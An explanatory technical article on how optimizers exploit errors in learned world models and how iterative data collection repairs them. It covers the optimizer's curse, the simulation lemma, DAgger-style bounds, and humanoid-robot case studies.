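# Correcting discovered model exploits through iterative data collection

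## What it means to exploit a model, and the loop that repairs it

Model exploitation is a failure of systems that plan using a model of the world. An optimizer searches for the plan with the best predicted result, and the plan it finds often scores well only because the model is wrong. One remedy is to run that plan in the real world, record what happens, add the recording to the model's training data, refit the model and search again. Control engineers have done this since at least the 1990s. Today the method is used mostly in model-based reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to choose better actions by testing them in a model that predicts their consequences.

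### A robot that learns in a simulator

In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for a humanoid robot to grasp a box by its handle and lift it off a table. They trained it entirely inside a learned simulator, a neural network they had fitted to recordings of the real robot.

The *state* is where the hand, the box and the table are at one moment, and how they are moving. An *action* is a command to the motors. The change to the next state is a *transition*. A *transition model*, also known as a world model or simulator, takes a state and an action and predicts either the next state or a probability for each possible next state. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. The simplest kind is a fixed list of commands, usually called a plan.

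Each step also earns a *reward*, a number that here is high when the box is in the air and low otherwise. The *return* of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount γ lies between 0 and 1. The *value* of a policy is its return averaged over many runs. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps that matter to the sum. It is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

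The optimizer found a shortcut in the robot's first simulator. When the hand moved into a lifting pose, the simulated box teleported into its grasp, which no policy can make a real box do.

### Exploits and prediction gaps

Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, give a definition that covers such cases. Write M(A) for the value of policy A in the model and R(A) for its value in reality. Policy A is an exploit if there is another policy B for which

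M(A) > M(B) but R(A) < R(B).

Suppose the lifting pose is worth 50 in the model and a careful reach for the handle is worth 40. On the real robot, the pose is worth 0 and the reach is still worth 40. The model ranks the two policies in the wrong order, so the pose is an exploit. The reward formula is the same in the model and on the real robot, and only the transitions differ. This distinguishes model exploitation from reward hacking, where a policy scores well because of a mistake in the reward formula.

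The definition concerns order, and the size of the errors does not enter into it. A model that overrates every policy by exactly 10 has no exploits, since its best plan is also the best plan in reality. A model that is off by a hair can have one, if two policies are nearly tied. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore adds a milder version that counts a reversal only when both differences exceed a tolerance ε. (Whether any imperfect model can be wholly free of exploits is a separate matter, on which the theorems are mostly discouraging.)

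An engineer can measure the *prediction gap*, which is the return the model predicts for a policy minus the return the policy gets when it runs. A large positive gap is the usual sign of an exploit. In practice nobody can check the definition directly, because that would also mean running policy B, which could be any policy.

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) reports an early and extreme gap between an agent's scores in a learned model and in the real environment. The agent was trained inside a learned copy of a video game in which monsters throw fireballs, and its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100. In some runs it learned to move in ways that kept the simulated monsters from ever firing. With the model's randomness set very low, the trained agent survived an average of 2,086 steps in the model and 193 in the real game, where an agent that moved at random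 lasted 210.

That gap of almost 1,900 steps also shows why a gap is only a sign of an exploit. At the low setting, the simulated monsters failed to fire whatever the agent did, so nearly every policy would have scored close to the maximum in the model, and its scores hardly distinguished one policy from another. Gaps can also be negative. At a higher randomness setting, Ha and Schmidhuber got 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the game, because the model had become harder than the game.

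### Why search finds the errors

A model can be right on average and still mislead an optimizer. Suppose 100 plans each have a true value of 0, and the model estimates each value with an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the optimizer picks the plan with the highest one. That estimate is about 2.5 on average, even though the plan's true value is 0.

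James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their figures for the expected disappointment, which is 0.56 with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. It keeps growing as options are added, but more and more slowly, and reaches about 3.2 with a thousand.

The proof compares the chosen plan with the truly best plan. The chosen plan's estimate is at least as high, because the optimizer picks the plan with the highest estimate, and its true value is no higher. So the chosen plan's overestimate is at least as large as the best plan's, which averages zero because the estimates are unbiased.

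When all true values are equal, the curse produces a gap but no exploit, because no plan is better than any other. If one of the 100 plans instead has a true value of 1, the optimizer picks it only about 8 times in 100. The other 92 times, the model has ranked a worthless plan above a good one, which is an exploit by the definition.

Two features of real problems reduce this effect. Errors that the plans share, such as a wrong estimate of the box's weight, raise or lower all the estimates together and don't change the ranking. The true values of good and bad plans may also be far apart. In Ben-Haim's example of three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the disappointment falls from 0.85 to 0.22, and the optimizer picks the right option 73% of the time instead of 33%.

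A third feature makes things worse, which is that a learned model is accurate where it had plenty of data and erratic elsewhere. If 90 of the 100 worthless plans have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other 10 have errors with a standard deviation of 3, the winner is almost certain to be one of the 10, with a predicted value of about 4.6. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) describes the same effect in control problems, in which a model may badly underestimate the cost of entering a region where data are scarce, and optimization then steers the policy into that region.

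How much a planner exploits a model's errors depends on its search method. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) tracked the gap between predicted and true results for two planners on a maze task. One planner followed the model's gradient, adjusting the actions in the direction that most improved the prediction. More optimization against the same model improved this planner's predicted result but not its true result, so the gap kept growing. The other planner sampled many action sequences and kept the best ones, and it showed practically no gap.

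### How small errors grow over a long horizon

Errors also accumulate along a single plan. The standard result here is the *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002. It bounds how far a policy's value in the model can lie from its value in reality. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ). Let the model's reward be off by at most ε in any state. Let its next-state probabilities be off by at most δ in *total variation*, which is the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. Then

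value error ≤ ε/(1 − γ) + γδ/(1 − γ)².

The second term divides by the square of one minus the discount, so even a small transition error can produce a large bound when the horizon is long. Suppose the rewards are perfect and the transition error is 0.001, meaning the model misplaces one part in a thousand of the probability at each step. With a discount of 0.99, the bound is 0.99 × 0.001/0.0001 = 9.9, out of a maximum value of 100. With a discount of 0.9, it is 0.09 out of 10. A horizon ten times as long therefore makes the bound about a hundred times as large. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that reward errors have a much smaller effect. At the longer horizon, a reward error of 0.001 adds at most 0.1.

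The original bound is somewhat loose. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derive the exact worst case, which is 9.0 for these numbers, and construct a two-state example that attains it. In the robot version of that example, the model predicts that once the robot has the box, it holds it forever and earns 1 per step, for a value of 100. In reality the grip fails with probability 0.001 at each step and the box stays on the floor, so the value is 91. Planning can produce a loss twice as large as the value error, because the model may overestimate the value of the plan selected using it and underestimate the value of the best one. Lobel and Parr show that the loss is at most this large, here about 18 points out of 100.

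The lemma requires the figure of 0.001 to hold for every state and action, but developers seldom know such a figure. They normally measure the average error on held-out recordings from the same source as the training data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version of the lemma that uses this average and adds a term for how far the policy under evaluation departs from the policy that collected the data. Optimization increases this term. A model can therefore pass every test on old recordings and still fail on the first plan optimized against it, so developers need to collect new data where that plan leads.

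### The loop

The remedy runs in this order:

1. Fit a model to the recordings at hand.
2. Optimize a policy in the model, and write down the return that the model predicts.
3. Screen the policy before it reaches the real system.
4. Run it, and record every state and action.
5. Compare the recording with the prediction, in total and step by step.
6. Add the recording to the data, and keep the old data.
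7. Refit the model to the enlarged set.
8. Repeat from step 2, until the gap for a freshly optimized policy is small enough for the purpose.

One pass through the loop is called a *round*. The loop itself is an old idea. *World-Gymnast* (2026), which alternates between refining a robot's policy and its video simulator, draws on Richard Sutton's Dyna algorithms of 1991. Ross and Bagnell describe control engineers who fit a model, test the resulting controller and, if it performs poorly, collect more data where the model needs improvement. The steps can also run at the same time, as the search, real trials and refitting do in *Rollback*'s robot system (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

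Screening depends on *epistemic uncertainty*, the uncertainty that more data would reduce. The next roll of a fair die is uncertain in another way, since recording a million earlier rolls does not help to predict it. A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to use an ensemble, which is several models trained separately on the same task. Their predictions agree where data are plentiful and tend to scatter where data are thin. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) use high uncertainty to mark where a model is open to exploitation. They add that people need no expertise to notice when a simulated object passes through a wall.

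When the screen gives a warning, the more common response is pessimism, which subtracts a penalty from the predicted return wherever the model is uncertain, so that the optimizer stays near the recorded data. This suppresses exploits, but it also rules out good plans that lie outside that data. The loop instead sends the policy where the model is uncertain, because recordings from there are the most informative. The screen then selects which uncertain plans to try and blocks those that could cause damage.

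The comparison in step 5 is more useful when it covers each timestep instead of only the total return. A return of 0 where the model predicted 50 shows that something is wrong, but the error can be identified from the first timestep where the recording and the prediction differ, when the simulated box jumps and the real one stays put.

Step 6 requires adding failed runs to the data along with successful ones, because a model trained on few failed grasps has little basis for predicting one. *VLAW* (2026), another system that improves a policy and a simulator in turn, names over-optimism as one of two main faults of learned simulators and attributes it to training data dominated by successful demonstrations.

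It is harder to say how much refitting helps. In one of Luo and colleagues' tasks, a robot pulls wooden blocks from a tower. In a typical simulator error, a block stays upright when it should topple, and the search counts this as a success. The robot succeeded in 64.67% of trials with a simulator that they froze after its first training, and in 69.33% with one that they kept refitting. With 150 trials each, that is a difference of seven successes, which could easily be chance. The robot's rate of touching the right block rose from 78.67% to 89.33%, which is firmer evidence. New data does not always help, however. Agrawal and colleagues fed their planner's own trajectories back into the model, and their gradient-based planning did not improve.

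### Adding data and editing rules

Some simulators, such as physics engines, compute transitions from equations that programmers wrote instead of learning them from data. Luo and colleagues point out that data can only tune a physics engine's parameters, such as a coefficient of friction. If the equations leave out how a soft handle bends, changing the friction coefficient can't add it, so someone has to write a new rule.

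Someone who edits a rule has to understand the error first, but can then see what the edit covers. For example, a collision check that stops hands from passing through handles applies to every hand and every handle. A learned simulator has no line of code that stops boxes from teleporting, so its developers instead add recordings in which the hand closes on air and the box stays on the table. The network adjusts without anyone having to diagnose the fault, but the developers have to test how far the correction spreads. It may cover all boxes or only boxes on that table, and it may spoil predictions that used to be right.

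Learned models are also limited by what they can represent. A problem is *realizable* if the true system is one of the models that the learner can represent, so that enough data of the right kind could in principle lead to it. The *agnostic* case drops this assumption. If a learner can fit only straight-line relations to a handle that bends along a curve, some error will remain after any number of rounds, and more data can only change where it occurs. Learning a model of a real robot is almost always an agnostic problem. Guarantees that assume realizability are stronger than those that don't, but they therefore apply to fewer problems.

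The loop also loses value as it runs, because it finds exploits by carrying them out. *Regret* is the total value lost over all rounds, compared with using the best policy from the start. If the best policy is worth 8 and three successive rounds earn 2, 5 and 8, the regret is 6 + 3 + 0 = 9. Two teams can finish with equally good policies but very different regret because one of them dropped many more boxes along the way. Adding up losses this way makes sense as long as the robot survives its failures and the next round can use them, but not when a trial could do irreparable harm.

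## One repair from start to finish: a humanoid robot's world model

The robot whose simulated box jumped into its hand is a G1, a humanoid made by Unitree. Amigo and colleagues describe the repair from start to finish, including how much real recording they added in each round, how they refitted the simulator and how the final policy performed on the real robot.

### The first simulator

The team began with 16.5 hours of *play data*, recordings in which the robot handles the box in many different ways instead of repeating the task correctly. They used these to train a video model that takes recent camera images and the next motor command and generates the next image, at ten images per simulated second. They trained it from scratch, with no earlier training on internet video, so the recordings had to cover a wide range of physical contact. A second network, the *reward head*, estimates the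 reward from the generated images and was trained on rewards that people had labelled by hand.

Play data suits this purpose better than expert demonstrations because an optimizer soon tries actions that no expert would take. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, using six video models trained on demonstrations. They gave the models other actions, such as slightly altered demonstrations and commands drawn from everything the arm can do, and replayed the same actions in a physics engine to get the correct outcome. On these unfamiliar actions, all six models' error in tracking the robot's hands rose, by 2.2 to 4.8 centimetres on a measure that also penalizes broken images. Adding such actions to the training data of one model, Ctrl-World, reduced its overall error from 3.8 to 2.9 centimetres.

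Amigo and colleagues then trained a policy inside their simulator. Each simulated run continued from about three seconds of real recording. The large video model generated the images, while a smaller, faster model supplied the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the policy. Training took about 4 million simulated steps, or about 111 hours of robot time, which gave the optimizer many chances to come across rare errors.

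### Two ways to find the errors

The policy found at least one other exploit besides making the box teleport into a lifting hand. The hand stayed at a distance, and the box slid toward it as if pulled by an invisible force.

Both exploits break the rule that a hand has to touch a box to move it. A likely cause is that in ordinary recordings a hand in a lifting pose usually holds a box, so a network can learn to predict the box from the pose. The team ran the exploiting policy on a real robot because doing so produces the missing recordings of an empty hand in that pose.

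People also looked for errors by probing the simulator through a headset. This doesn't require a trained policy, so it can uncover a fault before an optimizer does. But people try only the movements that occur to them, so they can miss odd ones that an optimizer would keep because they earn reward. People can also notice errors that make a good plan look bad, such as a simulated box slipping out of a firm grip. Running an optimizer's policies seldom exposes these errors because the optimizer avoids them.

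### Seven rounds of repair

The repair took seven rounds. The first added only 0.19 hours of real recordings, and the next four added 0.55, 0.74, 0.80 and 1.00 hours. The sixth round added 0.72 hours and the seventh 0.43. Together, these 4.4 hours made up about a fifth of the final data.

After each round, the team refitted the simulator with 3,000 training updates on all the data collected so far. The part of the simulator that predicts motion had originally taken 52,000 updates. Each refit started from the original pretrained model rather than the previous round's version, so damage from one refit could not carry over to the next. But every refit had to relearn all the earlier corrections from a growing set of recordings, in the same number of updates.

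The team also trained a new reward head in every round, which guards against reward hacking, where a policy produces an image that only looks like a successful lift. Since the reward head and the motion predictions both changed, the final result can't be credited to better motion predictions alone.

The hours recorded per round rose for five rounds and fell in the last two, rather than falling steadily as they might if each round simply left fewer errors to fix. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026), which describes another system that improves a policy and a simulator in turn, offers one possible reason. An updated policy makes different mistakes from the previous one, so it tests the simulator in new situations. But the hours measure how long the robot ran, not how many errors were left, so the fall at the end could mean that the simulator was nearly repaired or only that the team needed less footage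 of the last exploits.

### The test on the real robot

The final policy lifted the box in 8 of 10 trials on the robot without further training. Amigo and colleagues also published a video of ten successes in a row. The two results are compatible, since a policy with a true success rate of 80% would succeed every time in about one in nine runs of ten trials, and teams tend to publish their best footage.

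They compared this policy with two others. One was trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and succeeded once in 10 trials. The gap between 8 successes and 1 is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but it reflects the choice of optimizer, not the repair. The other policy imitated 231 human demonstrations and succeeded 7 times. Those demonstrations took 43 minutes of recording, compared with almost 21 hours for the simulator. One more success in 10 trials is no evidence that the simulator-trained policy was better.

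The team didn't report a real-robot score for a policy trained in the unrepaired simulator, without the seven rounds, so we can't tell how much of the 80% came from the repair. They also didn't report results for a simulator trained on 4.4 extra hours of ordinary play, which would show whether recordings of exploits improve the simulator more than the same amount of other data.

Their direct evidence for the repair is a visual comparison of the same exploiting policies in the original and patched simulators. The false movements of the box disappeared in the patched one. However, the patched simulator had trained on real recordings of those very policies, so the comparison doesn't show how it would respond to a newly optimized policy. The real trials are better evidence of that. A real box does not teleport, so a policy that relied on this exploit would have failed every time, and the final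 policy evidently did not rely on it.

If such errors aren't corrected, policies may learn to exploit them. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports several baseline runs in which policies partly collapsed into exploiting their simulators, which can lower success on the real robot even as the predicted score rises.

### Why the trials were affordable

These exploits were easy to test because they failed harmlessly. If a policy relies on the box teleporting, the robot raises an empty hand, and if it relies on an invisible pull, the robot waits for a box that doesn't move. The team also capped how far each joint could move in one step, which limited sudden motions. In the published video, a person steered the robot by remote control to put the box back on the table between trials.

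The robot's time was also a modest part of the resources used. The 4.4 hours of repair recordings are about as long as 1,400 of the human demonstrations. Training the original simulator took 64 high-end graphics processors (GPUs), and each policy training run took eight more. Letting the robot fail for an hour is worthwhile if the recordings improve the next 111 hours of simulated practice. It might not be if the policy could break the robot's arm, even if its trials were just as short.

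### Two other robot systems

VLAW and Rollback, two other robot systems from 2026, use the same loop in different ways. Both start from a policy that has already learned many tasks from camera images and written instructions, whereas the G1's policy was trained from scratch.

VLAW alternates between the real robot and the simulator, as the G1's repair did. In each round, the robot attempts five tasks, such as scooping food and drawing a circle, and the simulator trains on the robot's successes and failures. The retrained simulator then generates 500 attempts per task, and the policy trains on those an automatic judge accepts as successful.

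Rollback, the system Luo and colleagues built, runs all its steps at the same time instead of in separate rounds. One robot keeps working while 40 GPUs search for better actions in the simulator and 8 train the policy. Each search starts from a decision point in a real attempt, tries other actions and compares their outcomes. Another process keeps refitting the simulator to the latest real attempts. A search uses the same version of the simulator throughout, because outcomes from different versions would not be comparable.

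| | Amigo and colleagues | VLAW | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real data added | 4.4 hours in seven rounds | 50 attempts per task in each of two rounds | All attempts over about 8 hours |
| Timing of refits | After each round | After each round | Continual, during the search |
| Length of one refit | 3,000 updates | 50,000 updates | 400 updates to a small set of added weights, then 100 to keep the simulator fast |
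| Test against an unrepaired simulator | Visual comparison only | Accuracy of predictions | Accuracy of predictions and success on the real robot |

VLAW gives the clearest evidence for including failed attempts in the data. It replayed 50 recorded interactions in the simulator, 20 of which had failed in reality. A simulator tuned only on expert demonstrations showed 11 of those 20 failures as successes. After the simulator was also trained on the policy's own attempts, it showed only one as a success. However, it also showed 4 of the 30 real successes as failures, up from 2.

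The developers also had to correct the judge. When they asked it for a plain yes or no, it classified 8 of 18 failed attempts as successful in a sample they had labelled by hand. They then counted an attempt as successful only if the judge gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which cut the false successes sharply. Without that change, the policy could still have been trained on failed attempts labelled as successes, even with a more accurate simulator.

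VLAW's average success rate on the real robot rose from 46% to 74% after one round and 87% after two. A policy trained only on the successful real attempts, from the same number of attempts per round, reached 75%. Each average covers 250 trials, so the 12-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and it shows that the simulated attempts were useful. How much the simulator's repair contributed is unclear, because the developers did not report results for a policy trained on attempts from the over-optimistic version of the simulator. Chen and colleagues point out that simulated video may help a policy just by giving it more varied images, even if the simulator responds wrongly to actions.

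Chen and colleagues also ran an improvement loop on four real-robot tasks with two simulators. One was Ctrl-World, the model that VLAW builds on, trained on expert data. The other was their own, trained on a broader range of actions, and it led to higher success rates. Its training also included extra objectives that tie the images more closely to the commands, so the higher success rates can't be attributed to the broader data alone.

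Rollback's developers compared a frozen simulator with one that they kept refitting, a comparison that is missing for the G1. In block extraction, the tower task described earlier, refitting made only a small difference to the success rate. The differences were larger in their other two tasks. The robot threw a ball into a bucket successfully in 40.00% of trials with refitting and 26.67% without. In tabletop curling, where it slides stones toward a target against a human opponent, its win rate was 64.44% with refitting and 52.59% without.

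Before the search began, the robot's success rate was 25.56% in ball tossing and 51.11% in curling. Training with the frozen simulator added one success in 90 throws and two in 135 curling matches. Nearly all the improvement in those two tasks came when the simulator kept learning from real attempts. In block extraction, by contrast, the success rate rose from 56.00% to 64.67% even with the frozen simulator, so a simulator can be good enough for one task and not for another.

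Across all three tasks, the robot succeeded in 227 of 375 trials with refitting and 192 of 375 without. If refitting made no difference, a gap this large would occur in about one in a hundred comparisons. That calculation doesn't account for chance differences between policies trained in the same way.

Luo and colleagues also examined the simulator's errors directly by replaying the recorded actions of 64 curling matches. Refitting reduced the average image error by a third and improved the images in all 64 matches. In one match, a real stone stopped at the centre of the target, but the frozen simulator moved it to the edge, which would have changed the score the policy learned from. The refitted simulator kept it at the centre. However, the refitted simulator had already trained on these 64 matches, so it may be less accurate on new ones. The success rates on the real robot do not have this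 weakness because they come from new trials.

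## Collecting data where the current plan goes

Amigo and colleagues refitted the G1's simulator on runs of its latest policy and kept all their older recordings in the training data. Ross and Bagnell had explained in 2012 why a model needs both kinds of data. They formalized the loop of collecting data and refitting the model as an algorithm, and proved a bound on how far its policy can fall short of a good one. The bound holds even in the agnostic case, where no model in the class being fitted matches the real system exactly.

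### Why one fixed dataset is not enough

Researchers use the term *train-test mismatch* when optimization leads a policy away from the data used to fit the model. Ross and Bagnell illustrate it with a helicopter model fitted to samples near a desired flight path. The optimized policy leaves the path for regions where the model is inaccurate, and control fails.

A model's average error can be tiny on the recorded data and large on the states its optimized policy visits. Suppose that one in 2,000 of a robot's recorded samples shows an empty hand in a lifting pose, and that the model is completely wrong about those samples and right about the rest. The error on each sample is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities of every next state. It ranges from 0 to 2 and is twice the total variation used in the simulation lemma. Averaged over the recordings, the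 error is 2/2,000, or 0.001. If the optimized policy spends half its time with an empty hand in that pose, the average error along its own path is 1, a thousand times as large.

Imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's actions, has the same problem. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how mistakes compound. A program that errs with probability ε in the expert's states can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps, because one mistake leads to states that the expert never visited. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is up to 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes didn't compound. In their tests on a Super Mario game, the expert always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The program that copied it often got stuck against an obstacle, and more recordings of the expert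 didn't help.

*DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation, runs the learned policy, asks the expert for the correct action in each state the policy reached, adds the answers to all the earlier data and retrains. In a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, a driver trained this way, with one lap of new data per round, stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. A driver trained only on the expert's laps kept falling off however many laps it trained on, because the laps were nearly all alike and never showed how to recover.

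DAgger adapts well to learning a model because the correct answer is the state the real system moves to next, so no expert has to supply it.

### Two forerunners

In *Robot learning from demonstration* (1997), Atkeson and Schaal taught a robot arm to swing up a pendulum. The arm planned with a model that it learned from its own repeated attempts, because copying the demonstrated motion was not enough.

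In *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2005) proved that such a loop works under certain conditions. A teacher demonstrates the task, and the learner fits its first model to recordings of the demonstrations. The loop then repeats until a policy does nearly as well as the teacher.

This loop never sends the system anywhere just to gather information. Abbeel and Ng wanted to avoid such exploration because their autonomous helicopter first crashed while a human pilot was exploring the limits of its flight, moving the sticks through their extreme ranges until the rotor head broke apart in mid-air. None of the dozens of optimized policies they had flown jerked the helicopter back and forth like that.

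Abbeel and Ng's proof starts from the teacher's data, which make the model accurate about the teacher's policy. In the model, the optimized policy scores at least as well as the teacher's. If it does clearly worse than the teacher's in reality, the model must have overestimated its performance, so the real run must have passed through states that the model predicts badly. Training on data from that run improves the model in those states. The number of such improvements needed before the model is accurate everywhere is at most polynomial in the size of the problem.

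The argument holds only if the problem is realizable, because the model has to stay accurate about the teacher's policy as data from other policies is added. A model that can't fit both may lose accuracy on the teacher's states as it gains accuracy elsewhere. It may then underestimate how well the teacher's policy performs, and the loop can settle on a worse policy. Ross and Bagnell's algorithm deals with this by collecting exploration data in every round.

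### The algorithm

The *exploration distribution*, written ν, is a fixed source of states and actions to try. It can come from expert demonstrations, from a desired path with some noise added or from an existing policy that needs improvement. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Start with a rough initial model.
2. Optimize a policy in the current model.
3. Collect a batch of real transitions, tossing a fair coin for each one. On heads, take a state and action from ν and record the next state. On tails, run the current policy from a normal starting state, stop after each step with probability 1 − γ, and record the last transition.
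4. Add the batch to the dataset and discard nothing.
5. Refit the model to the whole dataset.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for N rounds.
7. Return the best policy found, or a mixture that picks one of the N policies at random at the start of each run.

The random stopping makes early steps more likely to enter the data than late ones, in proportion to their discount weights. With a discount of 0.9, a run lasts 10 steps on average.

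The optimization in step 2 can take a lot of computation, since it runs in every round. Ross and Bagnell point out that the model often changes only slightly between rounds, so the optimizer can start from the previous policy and run briefly.

### The bound for a model fitted once

Ross and Bagnell compare their loop with a *batch* method, which draws all its data from ν, fits one model and optimizes one policy. They work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, so lower is better. For the batch method they prove that

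J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + ε_plan + ½[c(π̂) + c(π′)] · H · ε_ν.

The symbols have these meanings:

- J(π) is the expected total cost of policy π in reality, with later costs discounted.
- π̂ is the learned policy, and π′ is any policy to compare it with, such as the expert's.
- ε_plan is the amount by which π′ beats π̂ inside the model. It is zero or negative if the optimizer found the model's best policy.
- c(π) is the *mismatch factor*. For each pair of a state and an action, divide the share of its (discounted) time that π spends there by the share of ν's samples that fall there. The factor is the largest of these ratios.
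- H is γC/(1 − γ)², where C is the gap between the highest and lowest possible cost of one step.
- ε_ν is the model's average error over ν, on the scale from 0 to 2.

If both mismatch factors equal 1, the error term is just the simulation lemma applied once to each policy.

No method can avoid the factor for the comparison policy, because nobody can learn to match a policy that spends its time where there are no data. But developers can keep it small by collecting exploration samples from an expert. If half of the samples come from the expert, the expert's factor is at most 2. The factor for the learned policy is harder to control, because nobody knows in advance where that policy will go. In the empty-hand example, it is one half divided by 1/2,000, or 1,000.

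With a discount factor of 0.9 and a cost range of 1, H = 0.9/0.01 = 90. If the model error is 0.001 and the mismatch factors are 1,000 and 2, the error term is ½ × 1,002 × 90 × 0.001, or about 45. When each step costs between 0 and 1, the total cost can't exceed 10 anyway, so the bound gives no information. A better proof would not remove the mismatch factors in general, since Ross and Bagnell construct problems in which the bound holds with equality.

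The best way to limit mismatch in the batch method is often to sample all states and actions equally, but with 10,000 states and 10 actions, the mismatch factor can still be as high as 100,000. Uniform sampling also usually requires being able to put the system into any state, which may be possible in a simulator but isn't with a real helicopter.

### Why the half-and-half mixture helps

For the iterative algorithm, the bound becomes

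J(best) ≤ J(mixture) ≤ J(π′) + ε_plan + c(π′) · H · ε_mix.

Here ε_plan and ε_mix are both averages over the rounds. ε_mix measures the error of each round's model on that round's mixture of exploration data and data from its own policy. The mismatch factor for the learned policy no longer appears. With an error of 0.001 and a comparison factor of 2, the error term is 2 × 90 × 0.001 = 0.18.

Vemula, Song and colleagues (2023), in *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL*, set out the main steps of the proof. The real difference in cost between two policies has three parts, which are their difference in the model, the model's error along the learned policy's path and its error along the comparison policy's path. Write e(π̂), e(π′) and e(ν) for the average errors on the two paths and on the exploration data. Then

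J(π̂) − J(π′) ≤ ε_plan + ½H · [e(π̂) + e(π′)].

The batch method has data only from ν, so it has to multiply e(ν) by a mismatch factor to cover each path. The iterative method gets half its data from the learned policy, so its training error already includes e(π̂). It needs a factor only for the comparison policy, since e(π′) is at most c(π′) · e(ν). That factor is never below 1, because the shares in both distributions add up to 1. Therefore

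e(π̂) + e(π′) ≤ c(π′) · [e(π̂) + e(ν)].

The sum in the last bracket is twice ε_mix, the error on the half-and-half mixture. The 2 cancels the ½ in front of H, which leaves c(π′) · H · ε_mix.

In the empty-hand example, the first model has an error of 0.001 on the exploration data and about 0.5 on the mixture. A fault that hardly showed up in the batch data now accounts for nearly all of the error, so the next refit can greatly reduce the error by correcting it.

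This is also why comparing 45 with 0.18 makes the iterative method look better than it is. The two errors of 0.001 are measured on different distributions, and 0.001 is usually harder to achieve on the mixture, because the model has to be accurate along the policies' paths as well. If the models averaged an error of 0.05 on the mixture, the iterative error term would be 9 out of a possible 10, which is lower than the batch method's 45 but almost as useless.

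The exploration data also need to be a substantial share of the mixture. If they made up only 1% of it, an average error of 0.001 across the mixture could mean an error of 0.1 on the exploration data, and the error term would rise from 0.18 to 9. A model could fit the learned policy's path almost perfectly and still predict poorly for the better policy that planning should find.

### Why the data from every round stay in

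The proof so far requires each model to predict well on data produced after the learner fits it. The learner fits a model, the optimizer finds a policy in it, and that policy then produces the data that count toward ε_mix. Low error on past data doesn't guarantee low error on the new data.

*Online learning* studies prediction in this kind of sequence, where a learner chooses a model in each round before seeing that round's data. The learner's regret is the average loss of the models it used, minus the average loss of the best single model chosen afterwards using all the data. This regret measures prediction error, unlike the regret defined earlier, which measures lost value. A *no-regret* algorithm brings the average prediction regret to zero as the number of rounds grows, even if an adversary chooses the data. This guarantee suits a loop whose optimizer tends to find the model's mistakes.

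With a no-regret learner, ε_mix is at most the error of the best single model on the data from all rounds, plus a regret term that shrinks to zero as the number of rounds, N, grows. This term typically shrinks as 1/√N, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds. In ideal cases it shrinks roughly as 1/N.

The simplest such learner, follow-the-leader, refits the model to everything collected so far, as step 5 does. A learner that used only the latest batch could correct one error, bring back the previous one, and keep repeating this cycle. In practice the learner minimizes a loss that it can compute from samples, which changes the bound slightly. Proofs of no regret usually require this loss to be convex, meaning that it has no misleading local minima, as with the squared error of a linear model. The losses of large neural networks aren't convex, so the theorem gives a reason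 to expect the loop to work for the robot simulators described earlier but doesn't guarantee it.

The amount of data needed depends on how complex the class of models is. Ross and Bagnell show that for some simple classes it doesn't depend on the number of states. But their sample counts grow with the horizon as 1/(1 − γ)⁴, so raising the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the count by 10,000.

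### What the guarantee covers

Suppose the optimizer works well and the exploration data cover a good policy. After enough rounds, either the loop has found a good policy or no model in the class has low error on the combined data. Developers can tell which has happened from the training error. If it stays high, more rounds won't help and they need a richer class of models. They can't use training error this way with the batch method, because it can be low even when the policy fails.

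The guarantee applies to the mixture and to the best policy in the sequence. The mixture's expected cost equals the average expected cost of the policies from all rounds, so the bound also limits how badly the policies can perform on average while the loop is running.

The guarantee doesn't always apply to the last policy. If the rounds alternate between policies with costs of 1 and 3, the mixture has a cost of 2, but the last policy may have a cost of 3. Ross and Bagnell prove that the last policy does about as well as the mixture if the distribution of states that successive policies visit converges, but not that this always happens. In their experiments, the last policy often did equally well. A developer who wants to be sure of picking the best policy has to run more trials to compare the candidates.

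### The helicopter experiments

Ross and Bagnell tested the algorithm on a simulated helicopter with a 21-dimensional state and four controls. The two tasks were hovering and the nose-in funnel, in which the helicopter circles a vertical axis with its nose pointing inward. They used three exploration distributions: the desired path with small random noise, the flights of an expert controller, and the same controller with noise added to its commands. They repeated every experiment 20 times.

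In one version of the hovering task, the controls took effect one time step late. This made the problem agnostic, because the model predicted the next state from the current one alone and could not represent the delay. Each method collected 100 transitions per round, for 50 rounds without the delay and 100 rounds with it.

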